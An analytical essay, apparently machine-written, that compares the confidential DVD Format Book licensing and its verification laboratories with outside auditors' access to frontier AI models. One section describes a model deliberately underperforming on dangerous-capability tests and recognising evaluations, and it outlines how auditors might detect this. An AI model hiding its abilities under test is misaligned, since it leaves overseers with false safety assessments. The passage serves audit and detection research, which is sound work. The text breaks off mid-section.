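# Closed, Fee-Gated Format Specifications and Auditors' Access to Frontier AI Systems: the DVD Format Books as a Precedent

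## What format specifications and AI audits are, and how they can be compared

DVD-Video is the format in which studios sold films on disc from 1996 onwards, and in the 2000s it was the main home-video format in most of the world. An industry consortium called the DVD Forum wrote its technical specification, the DVD-Video Format Book, and kept it confidential, though companies could pay to read it. Under the *DVD Format and Logo License* that Toshiba signed with an American disc manufacturer in January 2000, a copy of a Format Book cost US$5,000. The buyer also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that lets someone see information if they keep it secret and use it only for stated purposes. The DVD Format/Logo Licensing Corporation (DVD FLLC) later took over the licensing and announced that the programme would end on 31 December 2024 (DVD FLLC, 2024).

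The companies that build the most capable AI models also keep many technical details confidential, including a model's training data and methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who grant outsiders access to non-public information typically do so through bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. A stranger could pay $5,000 to read the DVD-Video Format Book, but access to this information has no list price, and an outside auditor has mostly needed the developer's consent.

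The DVD arrangement lasted for more than two decades, and a large industry of disc and player makers worked under it. Whether this suggests that AI auditors could also work under a closed specification depends on what information was withheld, from whom, and how closely a disc format resembles an AI model.

### What a format specification does

A format specification fixes how products store or exchange information, in enough detail that companies can build products that work together (interoperability) without ever speaking to each other. On a DVD-Video disc, for example, a directory named VIDEO_TS holds the files the player needs. One of them, VIDEO_TS.IFO, records what to play first and where to find each group of titles. Others, with names ending in VOB, carry pictures, sound and subtitles combined in a single stream. A player built to read VIDEO_TS.IFO from a different place, or its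 bytes in a different order, could not play the disc.

Many of the rules work only because they apply to both discs and players. In countries that used the PAL television standard, every disc had to carry at least one soundtrack in one of three audio formats, and every standard player had to support all three, so any disc would produce sound in any standard player. Optional features had no such guarantee. For example, the audio format DTS was not in the first draft, players never had to support it, and many early players cannot play a DTS track.

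Parts of the system were public. DVD-Video uses MPEG-2 compression, a published international standard, and the VOB file is a restricted version of a published MPEG file type. The Format Book specified how these pieces fit together on a disc with menus, chapters and several languages.

The same document is also the basis for conformance tests, which check whether a product does what its specification requires. Someone without the specification can see that a particular disc fails in a particular player, but will find it much harder to tell which is at fault.

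### Which legal rights involve secrecy

Four kinds of legal protection covered different parts of the DVD system. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. It generally does not stop someone from working out the same information by examining a product they bought (reverse engineering). Copyright protects the text and drawings of a document against copying, but not the facts and methods in it. A patent protects an invention for a limited term, even against people who arrive at it independently, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. A trademark protects a name or logo that buyers rely on to recognise a product.

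Toshiba's contract licensed the know-how and trade secrets in the Format Books and forbade copying them without written consent. It covered the DVD logo, which then belonged to Time Warner Entertainment, under separate conditions. Toshiba excluded patents from the licence and warned that the companies behind the format claimed to have some. The licensee, the disc manufacturer Future Media Productions, therefore had a second agreement, U.S. Philips' *DVD Video Disc and DVD ROM Disc Patent License Agreement* (1999). The encryption on commercial discs, the Content Scramble System (CSS), required another licence.

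The distinction matters to auditors because patents and trademarks do not hide information. A patent may stop someone from selling a DVD player, but anyone can read the patent to learn how the player works. Any lessons from the DVD case about auditors' access therefore come from the trade secrets and the NDA that protected them.

AI developers also have trade secrets, but they keep some information secret for security reasons too. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because criminals and hostile states could use the information. A leaked Format Book, by contrast, would at worst have helped someone make unlicensed players. This difference is a good reason to handle AI secrets with more care than DVD secrets, but a weaker reason to keep them from auditors, who can sign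 NDAs like anyone else.

### Frontier models and the claims about them

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose AI model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Such a model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine which output follows from which input. A training process sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model does well on its training data, which includes enormous quantities of text along with more specialised examples and exercises. Even the developer cannot tell what a model will do just by reading its weights, so the developer has to test it. Many models also write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer.

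When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. System cards contain many of the industry's safety claims, which are statements that a model lacks some dangerous ability or tendency, or that its safeguards work. An independent auditor, sometimes called an evaluator or assessor, is a person or body outside the developer that checks such claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information when they do this. Several of them work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have a professional stake in auditors' access, but they also know first-hand what the work requires.

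A DVD Format Book defines correct behaviour, so a reader can check whether a disc departs from it, but a description of how a company trained a model does not define what a safe model would have to do. An AI auditor therefore has to judge the model against something else, either the developer's own claims or an outside standard. Claims alone can be a poor standard. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only that it "thought about safety" before deployment, which an auditor could confirm without learning anything useful. They therefore propose audits against laws, company policies and good industry practice as well.

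The objects also differ in how often they change. A pressed disc never changes, and under Toshiba's licence, a Format Book counted as a new book only when the first digit of its version number changed. AI companies adjust their models and the surrounding software all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Three levels of access

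How much auditors can check depends on what the developer gives them access to. They might, for example, want to check the safety claim that a model does not hide its abilities in tests. Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do, so a model that deliberately did badly in a test of hacking skill could be released with too few safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

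Black-box access allows an auditor only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. The auditor could pose the same hard problems twice, once as an obvious exam and once inside what looks like a customer's ordinary request, and compare the scores. A large gap would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding no gap would show much less, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests, and the auditor cannot tell from a wrong answer whether the model could have solved the problem.

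*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's architecture. The paper also says black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for software that treats every query alike, but it cannot be assumed for the claim in the example, where the question is whether the model behaves differently under test.

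Some auditors get a little more, such as the chain of thought or the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. Brundage and colleagues call this gray-box access. A chain of thought in which the model plans to answer wrongly would be strong evidence that it did so on purpose, but finding no such plan wouldn't rule this out, because the written steps may leave out some of what led to the answer.

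White-box access is the ability to inspect or modify a model's weights and internal computations, rather than only ask the model questions. An auditor with this access can fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short extra round of training. If a handful of worked examples raises the model's score by far more than it could have learned from so few examples, it probably had the ability already. The auditor could also record the model's internal activity while it fails on instruction, then look for the same pattern when it fails without being told to. Neither method gives certainty, but both provide evidence that the model's outputs alone do not.

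Contextual access is access to information around the model: training data and methods, internal tests, incident records and staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls it "outside-the-box" access and argues that rigorous audits need it together with white-box access. For the example claim, contextual access could help an auditor find out things that would be hard to discover from the weights alone. The auditor could check whether training had rewarded low scores on dangerous tasks, or whether the test questions had slipped into the training data. The auditor might also learn from internal records that the developer ran the test many times and published the most reassuring result, or from interviews that the tested model was not the one customers use.

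Writers disagree on what white-box access includes. Brundage and colleagues include the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the training procedure and source code but typically not the data. For a comparison with DVD, it is more useful to define white-box access as access to the model itself and to treat all information about how the model was made separately, because a developer can grant one without the other. A developer might let an auditor fine-tune a model and still refuse to say what data it was trained on.

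On that definition, the DVD counterparts are fairly clear, though rough. Anyone could run a black-box test by buying a disc and a player and checking whether the disc played. An engineer who examined the disc's files byte by byte, or took the player apart, had something close to white-box access. The Format Book was contextual information. DVD outsiders started from a better position than AI outsiders do, because customers took home the complete disc and player, while a closed model's weights stay on computers the developer controls and customers receive only the model's answers.

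### What kind of precedent DVD could be

The Format Book licence was a private contract under New York law, with no force over an AI company or a regulator that never signed it. It was not a precedent in the legal sense, which is a court decision that later courts have to follow.

A practice can also be called a precedent when others copy it. Blu-ray, the high-definition disc format that came after DVD, may have copied DVD's terms. The *Application for IA* on blu-raydisc.info, the form for an "Information Agreement", lists a fee of US$2,500 for the first specification book, restricts the buyer to internal use and forbids discussing the specification with third parties. According to the site's *FAQ*, the agreement covers only study or evaluation, and a company that wants to make products needs a different licence. Toshiba had made the same distinction for DVD. Many companies belonged to both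 the DVD and the Blu-ray groups, so it is plausible that they carried the terms over directly, although the published Blu-ray terms do not mention DVD. Even proof that they did would show only that the terms suited the companies that set them.

In the remaining sense, which is the one that matters for AI audits, a precedent is an earlier case from which one can reason. Such a precedent carries no authority. It is useful only if the two cases are alike in the relevant respects and the outcome of the earlier one is known. The DVD case would support secrecy by AI developers if independent checkers had no access to the Format Books and the products were reliable anyway. It would count against secrecy if faults went undetected that informed outsiders would have caught, or if the checking worked only because the checkers had the books. It would show little either way if checking that a disc plays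 is too different from checking that an AI system behaves safely.

Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing who could see the DVD specification, who could check products against it, and who could publish the results. A laboratory with the specification may find a fault but be contractually barred from publishing it, while a hobbyist who is free to publish has only the disc to examine. The same gap between access and freedom to publish exists in AI, where Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. But companies can share secrets with auditors without making them public. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show confidential records to financial auditors and hire security specialists to attack confidential systems, under carefully controlled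 terms.

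## 1995 to 2000: How the DVD Forum licensed its Format Books

DVD was a compromise between two rival designs for a disc that would hold far more than a CD. Sony and Philips backed one, and Toshiba, Matsushita and Time Warner backed the other. According to DVD Demystified's *DVD Frequently Asked Questions (and Answers)*, a group of computer companies led by IBM insisted on a single standard, and the two sides announced a combined format in September 1995. Ten companies developed the specification: Hitachi, JVC, Matsushita, Mitsubishi, Philips, Pioneer, Sony, Thomson, Time Warner and Toshiba. They called their group the DVD Consortium. In May 1997 the DVD Forum, which any company could join, replaced it.

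Fogg (1996), in *DVD Notes from DVD Forum*, reported on a two-day conference in California that drew about 500 people a day, most of them from the hardware industry. Fogg wrote that the "number one question" was how to get the DVD specification. The only legal way so far had been to join the consortium, which cost $5,000. Fogg expected this policy to change soon, but noted that the books defining the older CD formats still cost money too.

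A year later, on 11 April 1997, the ten companies announced an interim licence, which Toshiba would sell on their behalf from 15 April on what the DVD Forum (1997) called "non-discriminatory and reasonable terms and conditions". Manufacturers no longer had to be members. But the promise of equal treatment applied to manufacturers of players, drives and discs, and the announcement made no provision for anyone else who might want the specification, such as a university or a consumer magazine.

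Toshiba's interim role lasted three years. On 14 April 2000 the ten companies handed licensing to DVD FLLC, a joint venture in which each could nominate one of the ten directors. According to DVD FLLC's *DVD Originators Establish DVD Format/Logo Licensing Corporation* (2000), the new company would also maintain and issue the Format Books, look after the DVD trademarks, and police pirate manufacturers and non-compliant products. Companies that had written the books and sold DVD products themselves therefore controlled who else could read the books.

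### Which layers of the format were public

The DVD specifications had several parts, each building on the one before it. Part 1 covered the physical disc, Part 2 the file system, and Part 3 the video application, which makes the files on a disc play as a film with menus and chapters. Toshiba sold Parts 1 and 2 together as the DVD-ROM Book and Part 3 as the DVD-Video Book. All of them required an NDA, although much of what they covered was also publicly available.

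| Layer | Format Book | Public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Physical disc | Part 1 | ECMA-267, first edition December 1997, free |
| File system | Part 2 | UDF 1.02 (August 1996) and an Ecma report on its use for DVD (February 1998), free |
| Compression of picture and sound | Part 3 sets limits | MPEG-2, on sale from ISO without an NDA |
| Menus, playback order and player commands | Part 3 | No official document |

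The founding companies themselves sought to make the specification of the disc's physical layer public. In February 1997, two months before they announced the interim licence, they proposed that Ecma International, a standards body in Geneva, write a public standard for the disc. Ecma International's *120 mm DVD* (2001), the third edition of that standard, defines four types of disc with capacities from 4.7 to 17 gigabytes. It gives the dimensions of the disc and its track, how bytes are recorded as pits, and the codes that let a player correct reading errors. Anyone can download it, and ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it as an international standard.

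The Ecma standard also gives the information needed to test a disc. It specifies the wavelength of the measuring laser (650 nanometres, give or take 5), the speed at which the track must pass under it, and the temperature of the room. A disc conforms if it meets every mandatory requirement for its type. Someone with the right equipment could therefore measure a disc from a shop and, if it failed a requirement, publish the measurement alongside that requirement.

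The file system's specification was public too. DVD uses the Universal Disk Format (UDF), which works on many kinds of storage, and Ecma International (2023) lists revision 1.02 of August 1996 as the one for DVD-Video. Ecma International's *DVD read-only disk* (1998) describes how DVDs combine UDF with the older file structure of CD-ROMs so that existing computer systems could easily support the discs. It also covers the extra restrictions on video discs, which keep the data simple enough for a dedicated player. With these documents, a programmer could write software that listed the files on a video disc and found where each began.

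Anyone can buy the MPEG-2 compression standard from ISO, but DVD allows only a narrow selection of what MPEG-2 permits, and Part 3 made that selection. Fogg gives several examples. The relevant version of MPEG-2 allows any picture width between 16 and 720 pixels, while DVD allows only 720, 704 and 352. MPEG-2 allows up to 15 megabits of video per second, and DVD only 9.8. MPEG-2 also saves space by storing most frames as differences from other frames, so a player that jumps into the middle of a film has to start from a complete frame. On discs for American televisions, DVD requires a new group of frames, with such a starting point, at least every 18 frames, while MPEG-2 sets no limit.

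Fogg collected these numbers from a conference booklet and company talks, then posted them online. So the consortium's members were willing to give away parts of the closed book when it helped chip makers prepare, but they withheld the complete, authoritative text.

### What Part 3 defined

The top layer had no official public document, but descriptions of it did appear, including a 1998 article for programmers by the software engineer Linden in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. According to Linden, Part 3 describes a simple imaginary computer that every player has to imitate. This computer has 16 general-purpose registers (small memory slots) that the program on a disc can use for any purpose, and at least 20 more that hold the player's settings, such as the current audio track. The program's commands can set a value, compare two values, jump to another place in the program, or control the video, for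 example by switching the soundtrack.

When someone inserts a disc, the player reads the navigation file VIDEO_TS.IFO to find the first "program chain" to run. A program chain lists scenes in order, each made up of one or more stretches of video called cells. It can also hold up to 128 commands to run before the scenes and 128 to run after. The first chain on most discs makes the player show a menu. When the viewer presses a button, the player moves to another chain, looks up where its cells are on the disc and plays them in order.

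The same mechanism handles parental controls. A disc can contain alternative program chains for the same part of a film, one with a violent scene and one without, and the player chooses between them based on the parental level the owner has set. A mistake in the navigation data could make the player show a child the violent version even if the picture, the sound and the physical disc were perfect, and a test of the public layers alone would not catch it.

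Program chains can also disable player functions. Each chain includes a 32-bit field in which every bit represents one function, and if the bit for fast-forward is set, the viewer cannot fast-forward while that chain plays. Linden remarked that publishers could use this to make people sit through commercials. Annex J of Part 3 listed the minimum functions a player had to offer, such as moving between buttons, calling up a menu and searching by time or chapter. Players could also have other functions.

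Linden's article shows what outsiders could and could not learn about the closed layer. Readers would know that one of 32 bits was for fast-forward and what kinds of command a player had to obey, but not which bit it was or the binary code for each command. They could understand DVD-Video but could not build a player or a conformance test. Linden also described developers who had made discs for Windows computers and then added navigation files so that ordinary DVD players could use them. The discs did not work because the developers had not followed the naming conventions. Linden did not mention whether they had read the Format Book, so the story shows how strict the rules were, but not whether keeping them secret caused the failures.

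### What a licensee agreed to

The January 2000 contract between Toshiba and Future Media Productions shows how a company got access to the missing details. Future Media filed the contract with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so the public can read the licence terms, though not the books.

Future Media had already received one or more Format Books under an NDA, "for evaluation purposes only". Within 30 days of the licence taking effect, it had to choose which books it wanted to use and for which products. Category I covered discs, Category II covered players, drives, decoders and anything that contained them, and Category III covered any other product that used information from the books, such as chips, video encoders and authoring tools (the software studios use to build menus and chapters).

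Clause 7.1 barred Future Media from disclosing information from the books to any third party. The company could use the information only for the development, manufacture, sale, "use and other disposition" of DVD products in the categories it had selected. It was also responsible for the secrecy of any subcontractor it hired. Elsewhere in the contract, it promised to notify Toshiba immediately if it learned of any unauthorised use of the books.

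Clause 2.4 excluded products that did not comply with the books or did not work with compliant products. For example, a company could not use the book to build a player with a better menu system if it was incompatible with existing discs. This clause most directly protected buyers, who wanted any disc to play in any player.

Toshiba promised little in return. Under clause 8.1, it gave no warranty that the information in the books was useful, or that a licensee could use it to make products that worked with other DVD products. A company could follow every rule and still have no claim under the licence if its discs failed in a rival's player.

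The licence ran until the end of 2004, and the two sides agreed to negotiate a renewal in good faith. When it ended, Future Media would have to return or destroy its Format Books and every copy of them (clause 9.2). Its duty of confidentiality would continue, with no stated end date. This was a minor inconvenience for a manufacturer that had stopped making DVDs, but it would have been more serious for an auditor, who might have to defend a finding years later without the document that supported it.

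### What access cost

Toshiba charged $10,000 for each combination of a book and a product category. Future Media selected the DVD-Video Book and the DVD-ROM Book in one category each, which came to $20,000. Toshiba deducted the $5,000 that Future Media had paid under the NDA, leaving $15,000. A company that wanted to make both discs and players from the same two books would have needed four combinations, costing $40,000 before the deduction.

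Manufacturers got their first $5,000 back as a discount on the licence, so reading the book beforehand cost them nothing extra, but anyone who wanted to read it without ever making a DVD product paid the full $5,000.

Prices were similar two decades later. DVD FLLC's *How To Obtain DVD Format/Logo License (2020-2024)* gives the example of a company that wants to make a video player. The company first paid ¥607,200: ¥550,000 for the NDA and a first book, ¥55,000 for an additional book and ¥2,200 for handling. It then needed DVD-ROM and DVD-Video licences at ¥1,100,000 each, for which DVD FLLC billed ¥1,652,200 after deducting ¥550,000 and adding a ¥2,200 bank charge. The total was ¥2,259,400, or roughly $21,000 at 2020 exchange rates and $15,000 at 2024 rates. Testing cost extra, and each of the two stages took about a month.

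Clause 2.5 excluded patents from the licence, and patent royalties were a separate and usually much larger expense. In October 1997 six of the founding companies offered a joint licence to their essential patents. The royalties were 4% of a player's price, with a minimum of $4 per player, and 7.5 cents per disc (Toshiba, 1997). Philips, Pioneer and Sony ran another patent pool, which charged 5 cents per disc, according to the January 2002 edition of the DVD Demystified FAQ. At these rates, a factory that pressed a million discs owed the two pools $125,000, about six times what Future Media paid for its books and format licences. Royalties on a $300 player totalled more than $30, according to the FAQ, so a manufacturer would have paid more in royalties on its first 700 players than the $20,000 it paid for two format licences.

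### The case for the arrangement, and the case against it

Supporters of the arrangement could argue that it kept products uniform. Everyone who received a Format Book from Toshiba had to agree not to use it for incompatible products, and a manufacturer that wanted to use the DVD logo had to have its products tested. DVD FLLC's *Nature of DVD Logo* describes the logo as a sign that a licensed manufacturer made the product and that it met the "minimum common requirements" of the format. Buyers could generally come to expect a DVD to play, and these rules plausibly helped.

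It is less clear that secrecy helped. The ten companies could have published Part 3 and still refused the logo to products that failed the tests. The six companies in the joint patent programme also licensed their patents only for products that complied with the DVD formats, so they could act against incompatible products whether or not the book was public. Ecma's standard for the physical disc had strict conformance rules too, and anyone could read it. The NDA added a promise from each reader that was enforceable even where no patent applied.

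The fees also helped pay for writing and updating the books. That is a good reason to charge, but not to require an NDA, since ISO charges for the MPEG-2 standard and lets buyers discuss it. Patent royalties weaken the case for charging too, because companies that earned several cents on every disc had a strong interest in as many manufacturers as possible making DVDs, and could have afforded to give the books away.

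The price list applied to everyone, which is a better point in the arrangement's favour. A small factory in Taiwan paid the same per book as a large American company, and it did not have to persuade Toshiba that it was important enough to get access. This was an improvement on 1996, when only consortium members could get the specification legally. The burden was still unequal, because the founders had written the books and already knew their contents, and $20,000 matters much more to a company that expects to sell a few hundred copies of a program than to one that sells a million players.

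Free software developers had a more basic problem, because they publish their source code so that others can study and change it. Clause 7.1 prohibited revealing the Format Book's contents, and code written from the book would reveal some of them, such as the position of the fast-forward bit. Even if a donor had paid every fee, a developer who used the book to write a free DVD player would have broken the contract by publishing the code.

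Some evidence suggests that the closed specification affected which programs existed. The January 2002 DVD Demystified FAQ lists at least three free programs for compressing video into MPEG-2, which requires only the public standard. Authoring programs also have to produce the navigation files that Part 3 defined. Apple bundled an authoring program with some of its computers, and Pioneer gave a planning tool to qualified developers. But the FAQ lists no free authoring program from an independent developer, and the cheapest authoring program with a listed price cost $75. The closed specification may not have been the main reason. DVD recorders still cost at least $500, so few hobbyists could have used such a program or wanted to write one.

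### Why the purpose clause mattered more than the fee

The fee was a manageable obstacle to a public audit. DVD Demystified estimated that preparing a Hollywood-quality film for DVD cost about $15,000, so $5,000 for the book was not extraordinary by industry standards. A consumer magazine or a university department could have raised the money if it thought the question was important.

Suppose a magazine had wanted to check whether the parental controls on fifty popular discs followed Part 3. Under the NDA, it would have received the book for evaluation only, and publishing a test of other companies' discs is hard to describe as evaluating the book. It could have bought a Category III licence and used the book to develop testing software for sale, but clause 7.1 did not list research, criticism or consumer testing among the purposes for which a licensee could use the information.

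Because the clause allowed the "use" of DVD products, a lawyer might have argued that testing a disc counts as using it. Even then, the magazine would have faced the ban on disclosure. It might have been able to report that a disc had failed, but not to quote the rule the disc violated. If the studio had denied the fault, readers could not have determined who was right.

The magazine could also have tried to avoid the contract by buying someone else's testing software. The January 2002 FAQ lists a commercial system that included a program to check discs for compliance with the DVD-Video specification. A customer who had never signed Toshiba's NDA might have been free to publish the results, depending on the seller's terms. But that customer would have had to trust the program, because they could not have compared its results with the text of Part 3.

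Toshiba could have allowed public audits by adding independent testing to the licence's permitted purposes and letting testers quote the rules that a product had broken. It could still have charged manufacturers the fee and kept the rest of the books confidential. Instead, the licence let only a short list of named laboratories officially decide whether a product conformed, and most of them belonged to companies that had written the format.

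## 1997 to 2013: Who tested DVD products against the books

A company that put the DVD logo on a disc or player had to submit the product for "verification", a test of whether it complied with the Format Book. The DVD Forum had set up eight laboratories for this work since November 1996, according to Stereophile's *DVD Forum to Start Verification of DVD-Audio Format Products* (1999). The January 2000 contract between Toshiba and Future Media lists eight "Class A Verification Laboratories" and sets out the testing procedure.

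Verification covered only products with the logo. A company that left the logo off still had to follow the book, but it did not have to prove this to a laboratory. Authoring tools and chips (Category III) fell outside the logo licence, so the laboratories tested discs but not the software that wrote their navigation data. DVD FLLC's last licence, for 2020 to 2024, still tied verification to the logo.

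### How a new product went through verification

A company that had built its first DVD player chose one of the eight laboratories and signed an NDA with it. The laboratory supplied a verification tool and instructions, and the company tested the player itself. It then sent in its results and as many sample players as the laboratory asked for. The company had to pick the samples in a way the laboratory accepted (clause 4.7), which made it harder to submit a specially prepared unit.

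The deadline was 60 days after the company first shipped the player. The company had promised not to sell non-compliant products under the logo, but buyers had to rely on that promise for up to two months. DVD FLLC later described the logo as a sign that a product had "passed the Verification", but under the 2000 rules a new product could carry the logo before it had passed. Blu-ray's rule was stricter. The Blu-ray Disc Association's *BD Products Testing Information* says products must go through a testing centre before they reach the market.

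Stereophile describes the equipment the laboratories were to use for DVD-Audio, a related music format. Software called a verifier checked how a disc organised its data, and a set of test players showed whether the disc played. For testing players, the laboratories provided reference discs that used particular features, such as navigation commands.

The laboratory told the company whether the product had passed and sent Toshiba a copy of the result. If the laboratory decided, in its "sole reasonable judgment", that the product had failed, Toshiba could ask the company to modify it and send new samples within 30 days, or longer if the laboratory allowed. Unlike an outside tester, Toshiba could also demand the information it needed to trace the fault, such as the name of the studio that had authored a bad disc or the supplier of a player's components.

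If the modified product also failed, or never arrived, Toshiba could either allow another attempt or declare a "Final Failure". After declaring a Final Failure, it could withdraw the logo from that product with 30 days' notice. Both steps were optional, so a failed product did not automatically lose the logo. The verification schedules did not require a recall or a notice to existing buyers.

The company paid the laboratory for each submission, up to $10,000 for a player and $5,000 for a disc, drive or decoder. A player that passed on its second submission could cost $20,000 to verify, as much as the two format licences that Future Media selected.

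For later models, a company with its own quality department could do the testing itself, again within 60 days of shipment. If a model failed, the company had to fix it or stop shipping it with the logo. It had to keep its test records for two years after production ended, but did not have to send them to anyone. A company without a quality department was supposed to use a "Class B" laboratory, but Future Media's contract lists no names under the heading for these laboratories. DVD FLLC's list of old notices, *Back Number*, includes a "Self-Test Reminder" for later models, posted in August 2015. Some licensees may have stopped testing by then, though the reminder could also have been routine.

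Toshiba's contract left the definitions of a "first" and "next" production model to separate test specifications. These definitions mattered most for discs, because a factory may press thousands of titles, each with its own menus and navigation data, and testers can learn little about one title's navigation data by testing another title.

### Who ran the laboratories

Founders of the DVD Forum ran seven of the eight laboratories. Hitachi, Matsushita, Philips, Pioneer, Sony and Toshiba each ran one, and Time Warner ran another through Warner Advanced Media Operations, its disc-making business in Pennsylvania. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a research organisation in Taiwan, ran the eighth.

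Most companies therefore had to show a new product to a competitor or go to ITRI. Toshiba had a further conflict of interest, because it sold the licences, received every laboratory's verdict on first models and ran a laboratory too. The contract lists the same fax number for Toshiba's licensing division and its laboratory. If Toshiba suspected that a product on sale did not comply, it could consult any Class A laboratory, including its own, and then order a check. But the licensee could choose a different laboratory for that check and owed no fee if the product passed.

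According to CDRinfo's *DaTARIUS Opens First European HD DVD Class-A Verification Laboratory* (2007), the laboratories not only applied the rules but also helped to develop the test specifications and tools and to interpret the format specifications. A manufacturer that thought a laboratory had misread a Format Book would have had to argue with people who had helped to decide how everyone should read it.

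The laboratories' owners had a commercial reason to test strictly, because they sold players and discs that had to work with everyone else's. If a new film froze in a Sony player, the viewer might well have blamed Sony, even if another company had made the faulty disc. AI developers have less reason to want strict checks on one another, since one company's model keeps working whether or not a rival's is safe.

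Laboratories also had incentives to be lenient. Manufacturers chose and paid them, so a strict laboratory could lose business. Future Media's contract did not stop a licensee from choosing its own laboratory, and if Sony signed the same terms, Sony's laboratory could have judged Sony's players. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a new developer paying one of the leading companies to audit its model under rules that the leading companies had written.

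The Forum eventually opened the role to a company that specialized in testing. In November 2007 it approved DaTARIUS, which sold quality-control equipment to disc manufacturers, as a Class A laboratory for HD DVD, the Forum's high-definition format. The Forum could evidently give a specialist the specification. But HD DVD lost to Blu-ray a few months later, so the appointment offers little evidence of how such a laboratory would have performed.

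### Who learned the results

Before the company submitted a product, it signed an NDA with the laboratory, based on Schedule D of the licence. The laboratory had to keep the samples and the company's own test results secret. The company had to keep the verification tool and the laboratory's verdict on its product secret. Toshiba could see the verdict. Other Class A laboratories could see it without the company's name or the model number, and they also had to keep it confidential. These duties lasted at least three years.

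Buyers saw only the logo. Even when a product passed testing, under clause 4.8 no statement from a laboratory or Toshiba counted as a warranty, including a warranty that the product would work with other DVD products.

There was a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A manufacturer might fix a fault within a month, and publishing every failed first attempt would have discouraged companies from submitting products early. The case is much weaker for a Final Failure, when the product had failed at least twice or its maker had not sent in a corrected version. Toshiba could have published a list of those products without revealing any of the Format Book. The Blu-ray Disc Association publishes the names of manufacturers that it found out of compliance in its list of *Non-Licensees with Non-Licensed and/or Non-Compliant Products*. These companies have no licence, however, so the list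 does not show that the association would expose its own licensees.

DVD FLLC also ran "Market Inspections", for which it took random samples of products on sale. Unlike in verification, manufacturers could not choose which units were tested. According to CDRinfo's *DVD FLLC To Run 2013 Market Inspection Tests* (2013), the 2013 round covered DVD-Video players, and DVD FLLC planned another for discs. The inspections used the same test specifications as verification, and Class A laboratories supported them. If a player failed on some point, DVD FLLC asked the manufacturer to improve it.

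CDRinfo mentions test items from the physical and file-system layers, which Ecma's free standards already described. It does not mention the navigation rules in Part 3. So an outsider could have used a published specification to check at least some of what the 2013 inspection covered.

DVD FLLC promised a summary of the 2013 results on a "Subscriber only" page. No results from that round or any earlier one appear to have reached the public. The share of players that failed would be the best single measure of whether the closed system kept products compliant. Without it, the DVD case is not evidence of how well confidential checking worked.

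### Whether outsiders could run the official tests

Each test specification set out what a tester should check and which tools to use. DVD FLLC told licensees that all of them were "downloadable as PDF files" and mentioned no fee or password. The Blu-ray Disc Association states that only licensees with a password can download its test specifications. DVD FLLC also restricted some pages, and it labelled the page for the inspection results as restricted. Anyone could therefore probably download the DVD test specifications, although the site may have asked for a password after a user clicked the link. This can no longer be checked because DVD FLLC closed the website when the licence ended.

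A tester also needed tools, such as the program that Matsushita (renamed Panasonic in 2008) sold for checking video and audio discs against the DVD specifications. Panasonic's *Mutual Confidential Disclosure Agreement* sets the program's price at ¥1,000,000, a little less than DVD FLLC later charged for one format licence. The agreement is for companies that want to make and sell discs, so a consumer magazine could not have signed it honestly. It lets those companies use the program only to test their own discs, not a rival's.

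The buyer had to keep the program secret for three years and could not reverse-engineer it. Panasonic gave no warranty that it was accurate. A disc maker with a Format Book could at least check a surprising result against the text, but could not inspect the program to find the cause of a discrepancy.

### The DV magazine test of 2002

By 2002, people outside the licence had an urgent reason to test DVDs, because many of the discs they had begun to record themselves did not play. Ralph LaBarge, a DVD producer, complained that manufacturers ran compatibility tests but "rarely disclosed" the results. He organised a test for *DV* magazine, which published his *DVD Compatibility Test* (2002) that July.

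LaBarge counted more than 50 combinations of recordable format and brand, and over 400 versions of DVD player. Testing one disc of each kind in one player of each version would have taken more than 20,000 tests, so he limited the testing to 39 kinds of disc and the players that five testing companies had available. None of the five made or sold recordable discs or players, so they were more independent than the Class A laboratories. They donated their staff's time, and LaBarge spent about $1,500 on blank discs.

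He copied two commercial titles onto the blanks and asked the testers to compare each copy with the factory-pressed original. A copy passed if its picture, sound and menus worked as well as the original's. The procedure for a full-size disc had 28 steps and sampled every area of the disc. Because the testers also played the originals in every player, they could distinguish a problem with recordable discs from a mistake in the title itself.

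In more than 2,400 tests, only about a tenth of the players played all 39 discs correctly. The worst brand of DVD-R for General, the most popular format, worked in 45% of players, and the best worked in 80%. LaBarge published the pass rates of the disc brands and named eight players that had played every disc. He withheld the other players' results because he had tested too few copies of each model to judge it fairly.

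At least one manufacturer, Maxell, publicized how well its discs had done, in an announcement reproduced in CDRinfo's *Maxell records top scores in DV Magazine DVD media interchange challenge*. Being able to advertise a good score gives a manufacturer a reason to earn one, and Schedule D did not let manufacturers use a Class A laboratory's report in this way. But LaBarge said in a February 2004 message, quoted by johnmeyer (2004) in *DVD media test results*, that he had continued testing without publishing any more results.

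### NIST's test of 2003

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, extended this work to computer drives with the DVD Association, which represented makers of DVD titles, and the Optical Storage Technology Association (OSTA), whose members made most of the world's recordable discs and drives. The committee designed a test that did not require the Format Books, even though at least one member, Jim Taylor, worked for Sonic Solutions, which sold authoring software and so presumably had a licence to use them.

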